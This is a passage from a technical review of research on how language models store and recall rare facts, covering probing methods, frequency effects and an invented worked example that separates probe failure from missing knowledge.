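| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

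Larger Gemma models are better at both storing and recalling facts. Direct recall rises from 6% of stored facts in Gemma3-1B to 47% in Gemma3-27B. The share of all facts that are stored but not recalled also grows, mainly because the larger model has stored so many more facts. The researchers conclude from this growth that scaling improves storage more than recall.

The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as storing 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and recalling 66% (0.9⁴). Results for the same fact are correlated, so the real effect is smaller but not negligible. GPT-5 recalls about 65% of its stored facts by the strict definition. Counting only the two questions that follow the order of the article raises this to 82.9%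 and removes about half of the failures.

A model may also be guessing some of the facts it appears to store, using clues in the article. To limit this, the team chose facts that are hard to guess and ran the models with thinking turned off, but a strong model can still infer a lot from several sentences. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training would measure how much guessing contributes.

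### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. These are the figures for Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled directly or with thinking, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

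The model stores and directly recalls 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones (the product of the first two rows). If it recalled stored rare facts as easily as stored popular ones, the 60% would rise to 80%, so missing storage explains only about 4 points of the 24-point gap.

The storage gap between rare and popular facts looks small partly because both storage rates are close to 100%. Rare facts are 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%), but among stored facts, rare ones are only 2.4 times as likely to fail direct recall (36.7% against 15.4%). A model that stores fewer facts overall can therefore have a much larger storage gap, as Gemma3-4B does. The recall gap is well above the storage gap in all the models except the three Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Researchers who train probes mostly use open models of about that size, so they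 can't assume that a rare fact is stored in their model because Gemini-3-Pro has stored it.

Thinking raises recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which narrows the gap, but popular facts had less room to improve. Of the stored facts that Gemini-3-Pro couldn't recall directly, thinking recovers 73% of the popular ones and 55% of the rare ones.

For models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and less than 20% of those that had failed the storage test. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has already stored. The model can first write down related facts, which may cue the answer as the article does. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues report that reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise practically cannot answer,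 but that inventing facts along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely.

### The case for missing knowledge

Researchers used to think that models got rare facts wrong mainly because they hadn't stored them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises two influential papers from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that models are unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up a text works where the model's memory fails.

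Li argues that a model with more parameters has room for rarer facts. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. Estimates of a model's capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the fact uses the capacity of two to five parameters. Li tested the argument with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity (these "probes" are prompts, with no trained classifier). Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

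Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This suggests a storage limit, because better training methods might have improved recall without adding parameters. But Li's questions come without source text, so a fact that is stored but not recalled counts as missing. The pattern Calderon and colleagues found in Gemma would also produce a rising curve, through both storage and recall.

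Some facts still appear to be absent from models in 2026. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, asking each model every question eight times, and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58% were unknown.

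The team offers two reasons, neither conclusive, for thinking that these facts are missing and not just hard to extract. First, for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight answers was right. But eight failures on the same question can all have the same cause, such as a poor cue. Second, a linear probe on the vector just before the answer distinguished known facts from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. This shows that the model's state differs when it is going to fail, which would also be true if the fact were stored but not recalled.

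The effect of thinking is better evidence that most of the Arabic facts are not stored. In Gemma-4-12B, thinking raised the share of known Arabic facts from 6.5% to 9.0%, so it recovered about 3% of the facts that were not known without it. In Calderon and colleagues' study, thinking recovered at least 5% even of the facts that had failed the storage test. The models and criteria differ, but if most of the Arabic facts were stored, thinking should have recovered many more of them.

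Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rare facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from pretraining data. They collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained none of the documented versions or included a wrong one. The three models with the highest complete recall failed on 2% to 3% of the questions, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed on 41% to 81%. Some of the questions ask for less obscure facts, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, which also appears on many ordinary pages. The results suggest that small models lack many facts that large ones have, though here too a model could fail either because it didn't store a fact or because it couldn't recall it.

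### Rare entities with an exact count

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured rarity more directly than studies that used page views or discarded web pages. It searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for the exact names of entities and compared frequent ones with ones that occur only once. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time for the frequent entities and 53.6% for those that occur once. On questions about events after its training, it was right about a third of the time, although *LUMOS* had removed the questions that the models could answer without options. One occurrence of a name may therefore be enough for a model to store something about the entity, unless the wrong options for those entities were easier to rule out.

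Linear probes scored 82.3% for the frequent entities and 84.3% for those that occur once. Ye and colleagues take the second figure, far above the model's own 53.6%, as evidence that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. But their probes predict whether an answer is correct, not what the answer is, so they could succeed by detecting how confident the model is. The 84.3% and 53.6% also come from different tasks, since the model chooses among four options and the probe only between correct and incorrect. The probes' similar scores on frequent and rare entities therefore don't show that an occupation probe would do equally well on common and rare names.

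### Right answers that models don't give

The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger in *Inside-Out* (2025), where Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues made a probe rank competing answers to the same question. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations, such as who wrote a book or married a person, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the correct one if it never came up. A linear probe then read the vector for the question together with each candidate answer and predicted whether the candidate was correct. Their measure of knowledge is

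K = (pairs with the right answer ranked above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right candidate higher in three pairs, its answers when asked whether each candidate was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe's margin was small, with scores of 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group".

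On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Hidden knowledge of this kind doesn't explain most failures. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and in about five out of six of those cases the probe didn't rank the correct answer first either. The main results are split by model and relation, not by popularity, so they can't show whether hidden knowledge is more common for rare facts.

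*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares two linear probes on the same vectors. One predicts the correct option and was more accurate than the model's own answers. The other predicts the option the model will choose, often with more than 90% accuracy. Probes can thus read both the correct answer and the model's wrong answer from the same vector.

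Some recall failures occur when a model turns its probabilities into text. Common sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that the right token for a rare fact is often among them. Reinforcement learning can make correct answers more likely, but only if the model sometimes produces them on its own. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model's occasional correct answers made them reliable.

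### A name is a weak cue

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it at least 30 words of the original article. A probe at the end of "Bobby Paterson" reads a vector that the model computed from only those two words. The model may need context about Glasgow, Friends Again and the other musicians before it can retrieve anything about him, so a low probe score on a rare name does not rule out that the model has stored facts about that person.

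*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests words that models failed to produce from a description in 21 attempts. Giving the model a single unit of the word's form recovered 50 percentage points more of the English failures than another attempt without the cue, and 30 points more of the Chinese ones. The model had stored these words but couldn't retrieve them from the description alone. An unfamiliar alias can also be too weak a cue to retrieve a stored fact.

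Recall also depends on the direction in which a fact is tested. In the article, Bobby Paterson's name comes after his band's, so the storage test checks whether the model can produce his name given the band. A probe for his band would require the reverse. Many obscure people appear mainly in texts about something else, and a model can learn to predict their names there without learning to retrieve other facts about them from their names. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the order of the article and 74% in reverse.

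When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. But a multiple-choice question shows the model the name "Love and Money", and the model could check that option by going from the band to its bassist, so success is weak evidence that the vector at "Paterson" contains the band. The same caution applies to *Inside-Out*, because its probe reads a vector computed from the question and a candidate answer, while an occupation probe is given no candidate.

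The 94.5% storage rate for rare facts does not extend to every rare name. The team chose facts that models were likely to have stored, took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and describes them as relatively prominent. Even the least viewed of these pages belongs to Wikipedia, which developers routinely use for training. Page views also measure how often people read a page, not how often its subject appears in the training text. A little-known Wei Zhang without a Wikipedia article could appear there far less often than anyone in the benchmark, and a model may well not have stored his occupation.

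None of these studies ran a storage test and a name probe on the same rare facts in the same model. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro, because a probe requires access to the model's vectors. They could do it with Gemma3-27B, which has stored about three quarters of the 2,150 facts and directly recalls fewer than half of the facts it has stored.

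## Experiments that separate a failing probe from missing information

A researcher can test the possible causes of a drop in probe accuracy one at a time. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a researcher studies an open language model whose pretraining text is public. The researcher picks 2,000 well-known people, each mentioned more than 10,000 times in that text, and 2,000 obscure people, each mentioned 10 to 100 times. Each group has equal numbers of musicians, footballers, politicians and chemists, so guessing gives 25% accuracy in both and the mix of occupations can't cause a drop. The researcher sets aside 600 people from each group for testing and trains a linear probe on the other 1,400 well-known people to predict occupation. The probe scores 96% on the people it was trained on and 45% on the obscure test group, a gap of 51 points.

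### Counting mentions in open corpora

The easiest source of term counts is a search index. For GPT-J, Merullo and colleagues used one called What's in My Big Data?, which covers several popular corpora, including the Pile. The index counts single terms and pairs of terms that appear in the same document.

Training usually cuts documents into sequences of fixed length, so two names in one document may never appear in the same sequence. Merullo and colleagues wrote a second tool for OLMo that searches the actual training batches. Running on 900 processors, it counted about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens in about a day. The two tools gave closely matching counts for the finished model, but only the batch search can give counts for a checkpoint partway through training.

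Both tools match strings, and a string can have several uses. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) used another index, infini-gram, to count singular and plural verb forms in the Pile. The paper lists 19.2 million occurrences of "avoid" as a plural and 0.9 million of "avoids" as a singular. But the count for "avoid" includes the infinitive "to avoid", so the true ratio of plurals to singulars must be lower.

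An entity linker can tell apart people who share a name and combine a person's aliases, but it makes mistakes and takes a lot of computing. Nishida and colleagues used one called DBpedia Spotlight, and for OLMo 2 they ran it on a random 10% of the documents. A person mentioned once in each of ten documents has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent from such a sample. The researchers left out names with a count of zero, which is reasonable for a correlation but removes many of the rarest names.

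Namesakes make a string count too high, and aliases make it too low. Suppose that 20% of the supposedly well-known people are really obscure people with a famous namesake, and that 10% of the supposedly obscure ones are famous under another name. If accuracy depends only on how well known a person really is, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to

30 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 21

Mistakes of this kind make a drop in probe accuracy look smaller than it is. The researcher can estimate how common these mistakes are by reading a few dozen mentions of a random sample of names.

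### Seen and unseen people with similar counts

The two groups behind the 51-point gap differ both in fame and in whether they were in the probe's training set. To separate these effects, the researcher pairs people who have the same occupation and similar counts, then randomly puts one of each pair in the training set. Symmetric sampling does the same for rare words. In the invented case, the probe scores 80% on well-known people outside its training set, so memorised training items account for 16 of the 51 points. Any explanation that concerns the vectors or the facts behind them could still account for the other 35.

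Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. For accuracy a on n independent items, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

If a probe is 80% accurate on 100 rare items, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is about 11 points, so many of the gaps researchers want to explain could be noise. Reducing the margin for one group to 2 points takes about 1,500 items.

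Putting each name in several sentences helps less than it seems to. If a probe's results for the same name correlate at ρ, then n names in m sentences each are worth

nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With ρ = 0.8, 100 names in five sentences each are worth about 119 items, not 500.

Matching also discards people who have no partner. A regression can use everyone:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(countᵢ) + β₂·seenᵢ + β₃·tokensᵢ + γ(occupationᵢ)

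Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe is right about person i, and seenᵢ is 1 if that person was in its training set and 0 otherwise. The last term is a separate constant for each occupation, since some are easier to predict than others. If β₁ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in the count multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.65, which raises 50% accuracy to 62%. Adding a term that multiplies count by seen would show whether being in the training set matters more for rare names.

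The coefficients are least reliable when the predictors are correlated. Rare names tend to have more tokens, and if count and number of tokens correlate at −0.8, the margins of error on β₁ and β₃ are about 1.7 times as wide as they would be with no correlation. The count is also an estimate, while the number of tokens is exact. Errors in the count push β₁ toward zero, and β₃ can absorb part of the count's effect, so an effect of exposure can look like an effect of tokenization. The regression also can't adjust for variables it leaves out, such as how varied the texts about each person are.

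### What the layers add to the input

Famous people's names might contain more clues to the answer than obscure names do. To check, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the input embeddings of each name's tokens, before any layer has processed them. This probe scores 35% on the well-known test group and 33% on the obscure one. The spelling is about equally informative in both groups, so the gap must arise in the model's layers. It could still arise because the layers combine the tokens of obscure names badly, because the resulting vectors lie in positions unfamiliar to the probe, or because the model lacks facts about those people.

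Accuracy is a coarse measure for this purpose, because it ignores how confident the probe is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a finer one. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any probe f in the family V can reach, where f[x](y) is the probability f gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no vector. With four equally common occupations, H_V(Y) is 2 bits. If the best linear probe reduces this to 0.8 bits, the vector holds 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 bits of linearly usable information.

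If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which no processing can increase. Processing can create usable information when V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, the layers of a language model can turn a name into a vector from which a linear probe can predict the person's occupation.

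Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have a lot of total information but little that is usable. Suppose a person is a musician exactly when two entries of the vector have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Those entries determine the answer, but a linear probe can learn nothing from their signs.

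For rare items, the definition calls for the best probe for those items, which may not be the best one for common items. The invented probe is right about 45% of the obscure people. Suppose it gives the correct occupation a probability of 0.95 in those cases and 0.01 in the rest. Its average cost is then 3.7 bits, well above the 2 bits for guessing, although its accuracy beats guessing. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the vectors are worse than useless. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single items,

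log₂ f[x](y) − log₂ f[∅](y)

where f[∅] is the prediction without a vector. It is negative wherever the probe would have done better by ignoring the vector, so it can show which names cause the trouble.

Usable information also takes many items to measure. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N items. One term depends on how flexible the probe family is, and the other is 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where B limits the size of the log probabilities and the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. Suppose the probe never gives any occupation a probability below 1%. With 100 items and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 3.6 bits, more than the 2 bits of information available. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound provides no guarantee for a typical set of rare names.

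### Conditional probing

Subtracting the embedding probe's score from the layer probe's score can underestimate what the layer adds. Suppose the input embeddings give 0.2 bits about occupation through spelling, while a middle layer has lost the spelling but gained 0.5 bits from memory. The difference is 0.3 bits, although the layer has added 0.5. This matters for names split into several tokens, because middle layers tend to lose information about the individual tokens.

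Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid the problem by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the baseline vector and h is the layer's vector, they compute

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the brackets join two vectors end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros, and Perf is the probe's performance, here measured in bits. Anything that h merely repeats from B earns no credit, and h loses nothing by leaving it out.

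The method was tested with linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that seemed to decay in later layers was information the input embeddings already held. For named entities, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the trend.

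The baseline could also be a person's pretraining count. The result would then show what the vector reveals about occupation beyond how well known the person is, which guards against a probe that labels every famous person a footballer. The large input is a drawback for rare items. With two vectors of 4,096 entries, a linear probe for four occupations has more than 32,000 weights, and the researcher has 1,400 obscure people to train it on. Hewitt and colleagues set aside how many examples a probe needs, but with rare names the number of examples can decide the result.

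### Refitting the probe and timing how it learns

So far the probe has trained only on well-known people. The researcher now trains it on 700 well-known and 700 obscure people, which keeps the total at 1,400. Accuracy rises from 45% to 57% on obscure people and falls from 80% to 78% on well-known people. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 21. As in the signal-and-offset model, retraining can correct for a shift in the vectors' position, so the old probe caused 14 points of the original gap. The remaining 21 points could come from a weaker signal, an unsuitable layer, too few examples or missing facts.

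To test whether the probe has too few training examples, the researcher doubles the training set to 1,400 people from each group. Accuracy rises by 2 points in both groups, to 59% and 80%, so adding more people from the same groups probably wouldn't close the gap.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this kind of learning curve into a single number. Imagine that Alice has to send Bob the labels for vectors they both have, in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

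L = t₁·log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block of labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. Voita and Titov used it on ELMo with real part-of-speech tags and with the random tags of a control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
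|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was almost twice as long because the probe had to learn them word by word. Code length also changed less than accuracy when Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and random seed. In classifying named entities by type, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 95.0% accurate, compared with 93.5% for a copy with random weights above the embeddings, but the code for the copy was about 30% longer (35 kilobits against 27).

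The code length is a sum over items, so a researcher can total it separately for rare and common ones. In running text that comparison would be unfair, because the probe has usually been trained on earlier occurrences of a common word but not of a rare one. A list in which each person appears once avoids this problem. Here are invented code lengths for 800 people from each group, in bits per person.

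| | First 100 | Next 100 | Next 200 | Last 400 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 850 |
| Obscure people | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1,330 |

The code for obscure people is longer mostly because of what the probe still can't predict about them at the end, not because it learns about them more slowly. At the final rates, encoding 800 people would take 640 bits for the well-known group and 1,200 bits for the obscure one. Learning added 210 bits for the well-known group and only 130 for the obscure one.

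The next step is to vary the layer and token position that the probe reads. The best layer may be later for obscure names than for well-known ones, because names of several tokens take longer to assemble. The token after the name is also worth trying, in case the model retrieves the occupation only there. The researcher has to choose the layer and position using people outside the test group. If 32 layers each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors on 100 test items, the best-scoring layer would look about 8 points better than it is by luck alone. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller. In the invented case, a later layer raises accuracy on obscure people to 62%, while the best figure for well-known people stays at 80%, which narrows the gap to 18 points.

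### Changing the sentence or the name

To test whether the vector of an obscure name can hold an occupation in a form that the probe can use, the researcher states the occupation before the name, as in "the chemist Wei Zhang". The same probe, without retraining, now scores 92% on obscure people and 96% on well-known ones, so the form of the vector is not the main obstacle. The test doesn't show whether the model has stored any of these occupations, because the sentence supplies them.

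A weaker hint, such as a person's city and colleagues, can show whether the model needs a better cue to retrieve what it has stored. But a hint can also suggest the answer by itself, as "on stage in Glasgow" suggests a musician whoever the person is. The researcher therefore also puts each hint in front of invented names, and counts only how much more it improves results for real names than for invented ones.

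A researcher can measure the effect of the name itself by testing the probe on two names for the same person, as RedirectQA does for models' answers. The researcher finds 300 well-known people with a rarely used alias that shares no word with their usual name. The probe scores 80% on the usual names and 66% on the aliases, so an unfamiliar name can lower the score by 14 points even when the model was trained on plenty of text about the person. The drop may be different for obscure people, because the few texts about them mostly use their ordinary names, whereas the model may never have learned whom an alias refers to.

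### Asking the model

The probe still fails on 228 of the 600 obscure people and 120 of the 600 well-known ones. The researcher asks the model for these people's occupations in several wordings. If the model gets a person's occupation wrong, the researcher tests whether the model stored it by having the model complete a sentence from its training text in which the occupation comes after the name.

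The method of testing a model affects the result. In White and Arase's grammar tests, rare words made correct sentences much less probable, but the models still mostly gave them higher probabilities than the incorrect ones. The probability of the right answer can therefore fall with rarity even when the model still ranks it first. Direct questions can also fail for reasons other than rarity. On pairs with common words, Gemma-4-E4B was right 56.4% of the time when White and Arase asked it whether each sentence was acceptable, and 78.3% of the time when they compared the sentences' probabilities.

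Lucky guesses need a correction. With four equally common occupations, a model that answered "footballer" every time would be right about a quarter of these people. If it answers correctly for 96 of the 228 obscure people, the number it really knows is about

(96 − 0.25 × 228)/0.75 = 52

After the same correction everywhere, the probe's failures divide as follows.

| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
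|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | 90 | 52 |
| The model only completes its training text correctly | 20 | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | 116 |
| All failures of the probe | 120 | 228 |

The model has stored the facts about the people in the first row. It has also stored the facts in the second row but does not recall them from the name. The facts in the third row are most likely missing, although a better cue might still retrieve some of them.

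A probe's results may not match the model's answers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that results from syntax probes do not explain how well models do on syntax tests. The table therefore compares the probe's result with the model's answer for each person.

### Intervening on the vector

For the 52 obscure people in the first row, either the vector contains the occupation and the probe fails to decode it, or the model gets the occupation from somewhere else. To test which, the researcher copies the vector at the end of a chemist's name into the same position in a question about a footballer. If the model now answers "chemist", the copied vector was enough to produce that answer. If it still answers "footballer", the occupation probably came from elsewhere, such as the earlier tokens of the footballer's name.

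A successful transfer may mean that the vector contains the occupation, or only that it identifies the person and later layers look up the occupation. If the transfer works from an early layer but the probe can read the occupation only from a later one, a lookup between the two layers is the more likely explanation.

Interventions are also useful when a probe succeeds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied and so was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway, so a model doesn't always use a property that a probe can read. The causality test is one intervention that can check whether it does. Merullo and colleagues found that the test's linear map can be built as well from eight examples the model gets wrong as from eight it gets right. This helps with rare facts, since the model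 may get few of them right.

### The verdict on the invented probe

Of the original 51 points, memorised training items account for 16, the probe's lack of training on obscure names for 14, and the choice of layer for 3, which leaves 18. These shares depend partly on the order of the tests. If the researcher had changed the layer before retraining the probe, the choice of layer might have seemed to matter more.

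The remaining 18-point gap equals 108 extra probe failures among the obscure people. Compared with the well-known group, they have 106 more failures with no sign of a stored fact, 40 more where the fact is stored but not recalled, and 38 fewer where the model can answer. Missing facts are therefore the main cause of the remaining gap, while the probe's training and the choice of layer account for about two thirds of the original gap.

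### Training models on chosen counts

Rare names differ from common ones in ways that matching can't fully remove, so the strongest design sets how often each word occurs before training. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) did this to study the rule that a verb agrees with its subject in number. They chose 60 verbs and removed every sentence containing them from the English Wikipedia. Then they put sentences back so that each singular and each plural form occurred exactly n times, and pretrained a new BERT on the result for each of nine values of n from 1 to 10,000. The changes affected less than 1% of the text, so the models hardly differed in other respects.

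The test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The isometry in the gulf markets santa catalina island", so only the subject showed which verb form was right. BERT made fewer errors on verbs that appeared more often in its training data. That could mean it hadn't learned whether a rare form was singular or plural, or that it failed to apply the agreement rule to rare verbs.

Two probes, each a small multilayer network, helped separate these explanations. The first took the vector at the hidden verb and predicted whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural. Its accuracy didn't depend on how often the verb appeared in BERT's training data. The second took the vector of the verb itself, with the subject hidden, and predicted the verb's number. It was much more accurate for verbs that appeared more often in training. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's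 own. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT applies the agreement rule but often fails to learn the number of a rare verb, which takes somewhere between 10 and 100 examples.

The verb probe was trained on 331 other verbs and wasn't refit on the rare ones, so a shift in the vectors' position could explain some of its errors. But BERT doesn't use the probe to choose a verb form, so if the probe alone were at fault, we wouldn't expect its errors to account for so many of BERT's. Each verb form was a single token, so BERT had no access to the "-s" in "adds". Models that split words may need fewer examples.

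A second experiment kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied how often the other appeared. When the other form was much more common, BERT tended to choose it even where it was wrong. The verb probe was no less accurate in these cases. The information was still in the vector, so a model's error doesn't show that information is missing either.

The same study also found that BERT made more errors on new combinations of words it had seen in training. On ordinary sentences, its error rate was 3.3% for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in its training text and 8.8% for pairs that hadn't. Choosing whichever pair was more frequent in training would give a 50% error rate on the new pairs.

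Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, kept the vocabulary fixed and varied how predictable the subject-verb pairs were. They trained small transformers on 12,000 artificial sentences. The nouns in each sentence were all singular or all plural, so the verb could be agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun. A verb's r-th most common subject had a probability proportional to 1/r^α. The models learned to make the verb agree with its subject, even in new pairs, when α was about 1.4, which means that the most common subject appears in about 40% of a verb's occurrences. They did worse when every subject was equally likely and when each verb had only one subject. Experiments therefore have to control how predictably words occur together as well as how often each word occurs.

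*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) edited natural training text to change how often certain verbs appeared in the active and the passive. These edits changed the models' judgments of whether those verbs can be passive. Changing the nouns that appeared with a verb also affected the judgments.

An equivalent experiment for the occupation probe would use invented people with randomly assigned occupations, and each person would appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 texts, some in varied wording and some repeated. One training run could include people with different counts, which would take less compute than training a new model for every count. Invented items also don't appear elsewhere in the training data. *LECAT* (2026) trains a small GPT-2 on children's stories and adds made-up categories, such as "valins", at every hundredth sample. *Learned,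 Then Lost* (2026), which inserts a single passage during pretraining, illustrates the risk of using real names. A check of its corpus found that the model had also been trained on an article about Nicol, one of the names in the experiment.

Fine-tuning takes even less compute. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tripled or equalised the frequency of verb constructions in fine-tuning data for GPT-2. But fine-tuning only adds to what a model has already read, so we still don't know how many times it has seen a given construction in total.

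### Why a failed probe can't prove absence

A probe's score gives a lower limit on the information in a vector. If H_q(Y|X) is the average number of bits that a probe q leaves unexplained, then, as Pimentel and colleagues show,

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|X)

A probe can underestimate the information in a model's representations. The size of the underestimate depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, which is unknown. So even if a probe does no better than guessing, the representations could contain any amount of information about the property being probed. That information might be detectable with another family of probes, more examples or a different layer.

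Strictly speaking, a model's vectors almost never lack information about a person's occupation. As long as different names have different vectors, a lookup table could match each vector to the right occupation, even for someone the model never read about. When researchers say the information is missing, they usually mean that the model didn't supply it, and a probe's failure can't establish that.

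The training text can help show whether a fact is missing from the model. If a person doesn't appear in the text, the model can't have stored that person's occupation, and a probe must rely on spelling and guesswork. People who became known after the text was collected can therefore show what a probe scores when the fact is missing. Suppose the probe in the invented example scores 33% on such people. Its 62% on obscure people is far higher, so the model must have supplied many of their occupations. If the probe scores 36% on the 100 people with the fewest mentions, that is close to its score on people absent from the training text. But the margin of error on 100 people is 9 points, so the probe's true accuracy on people like them could be as high as 45%.
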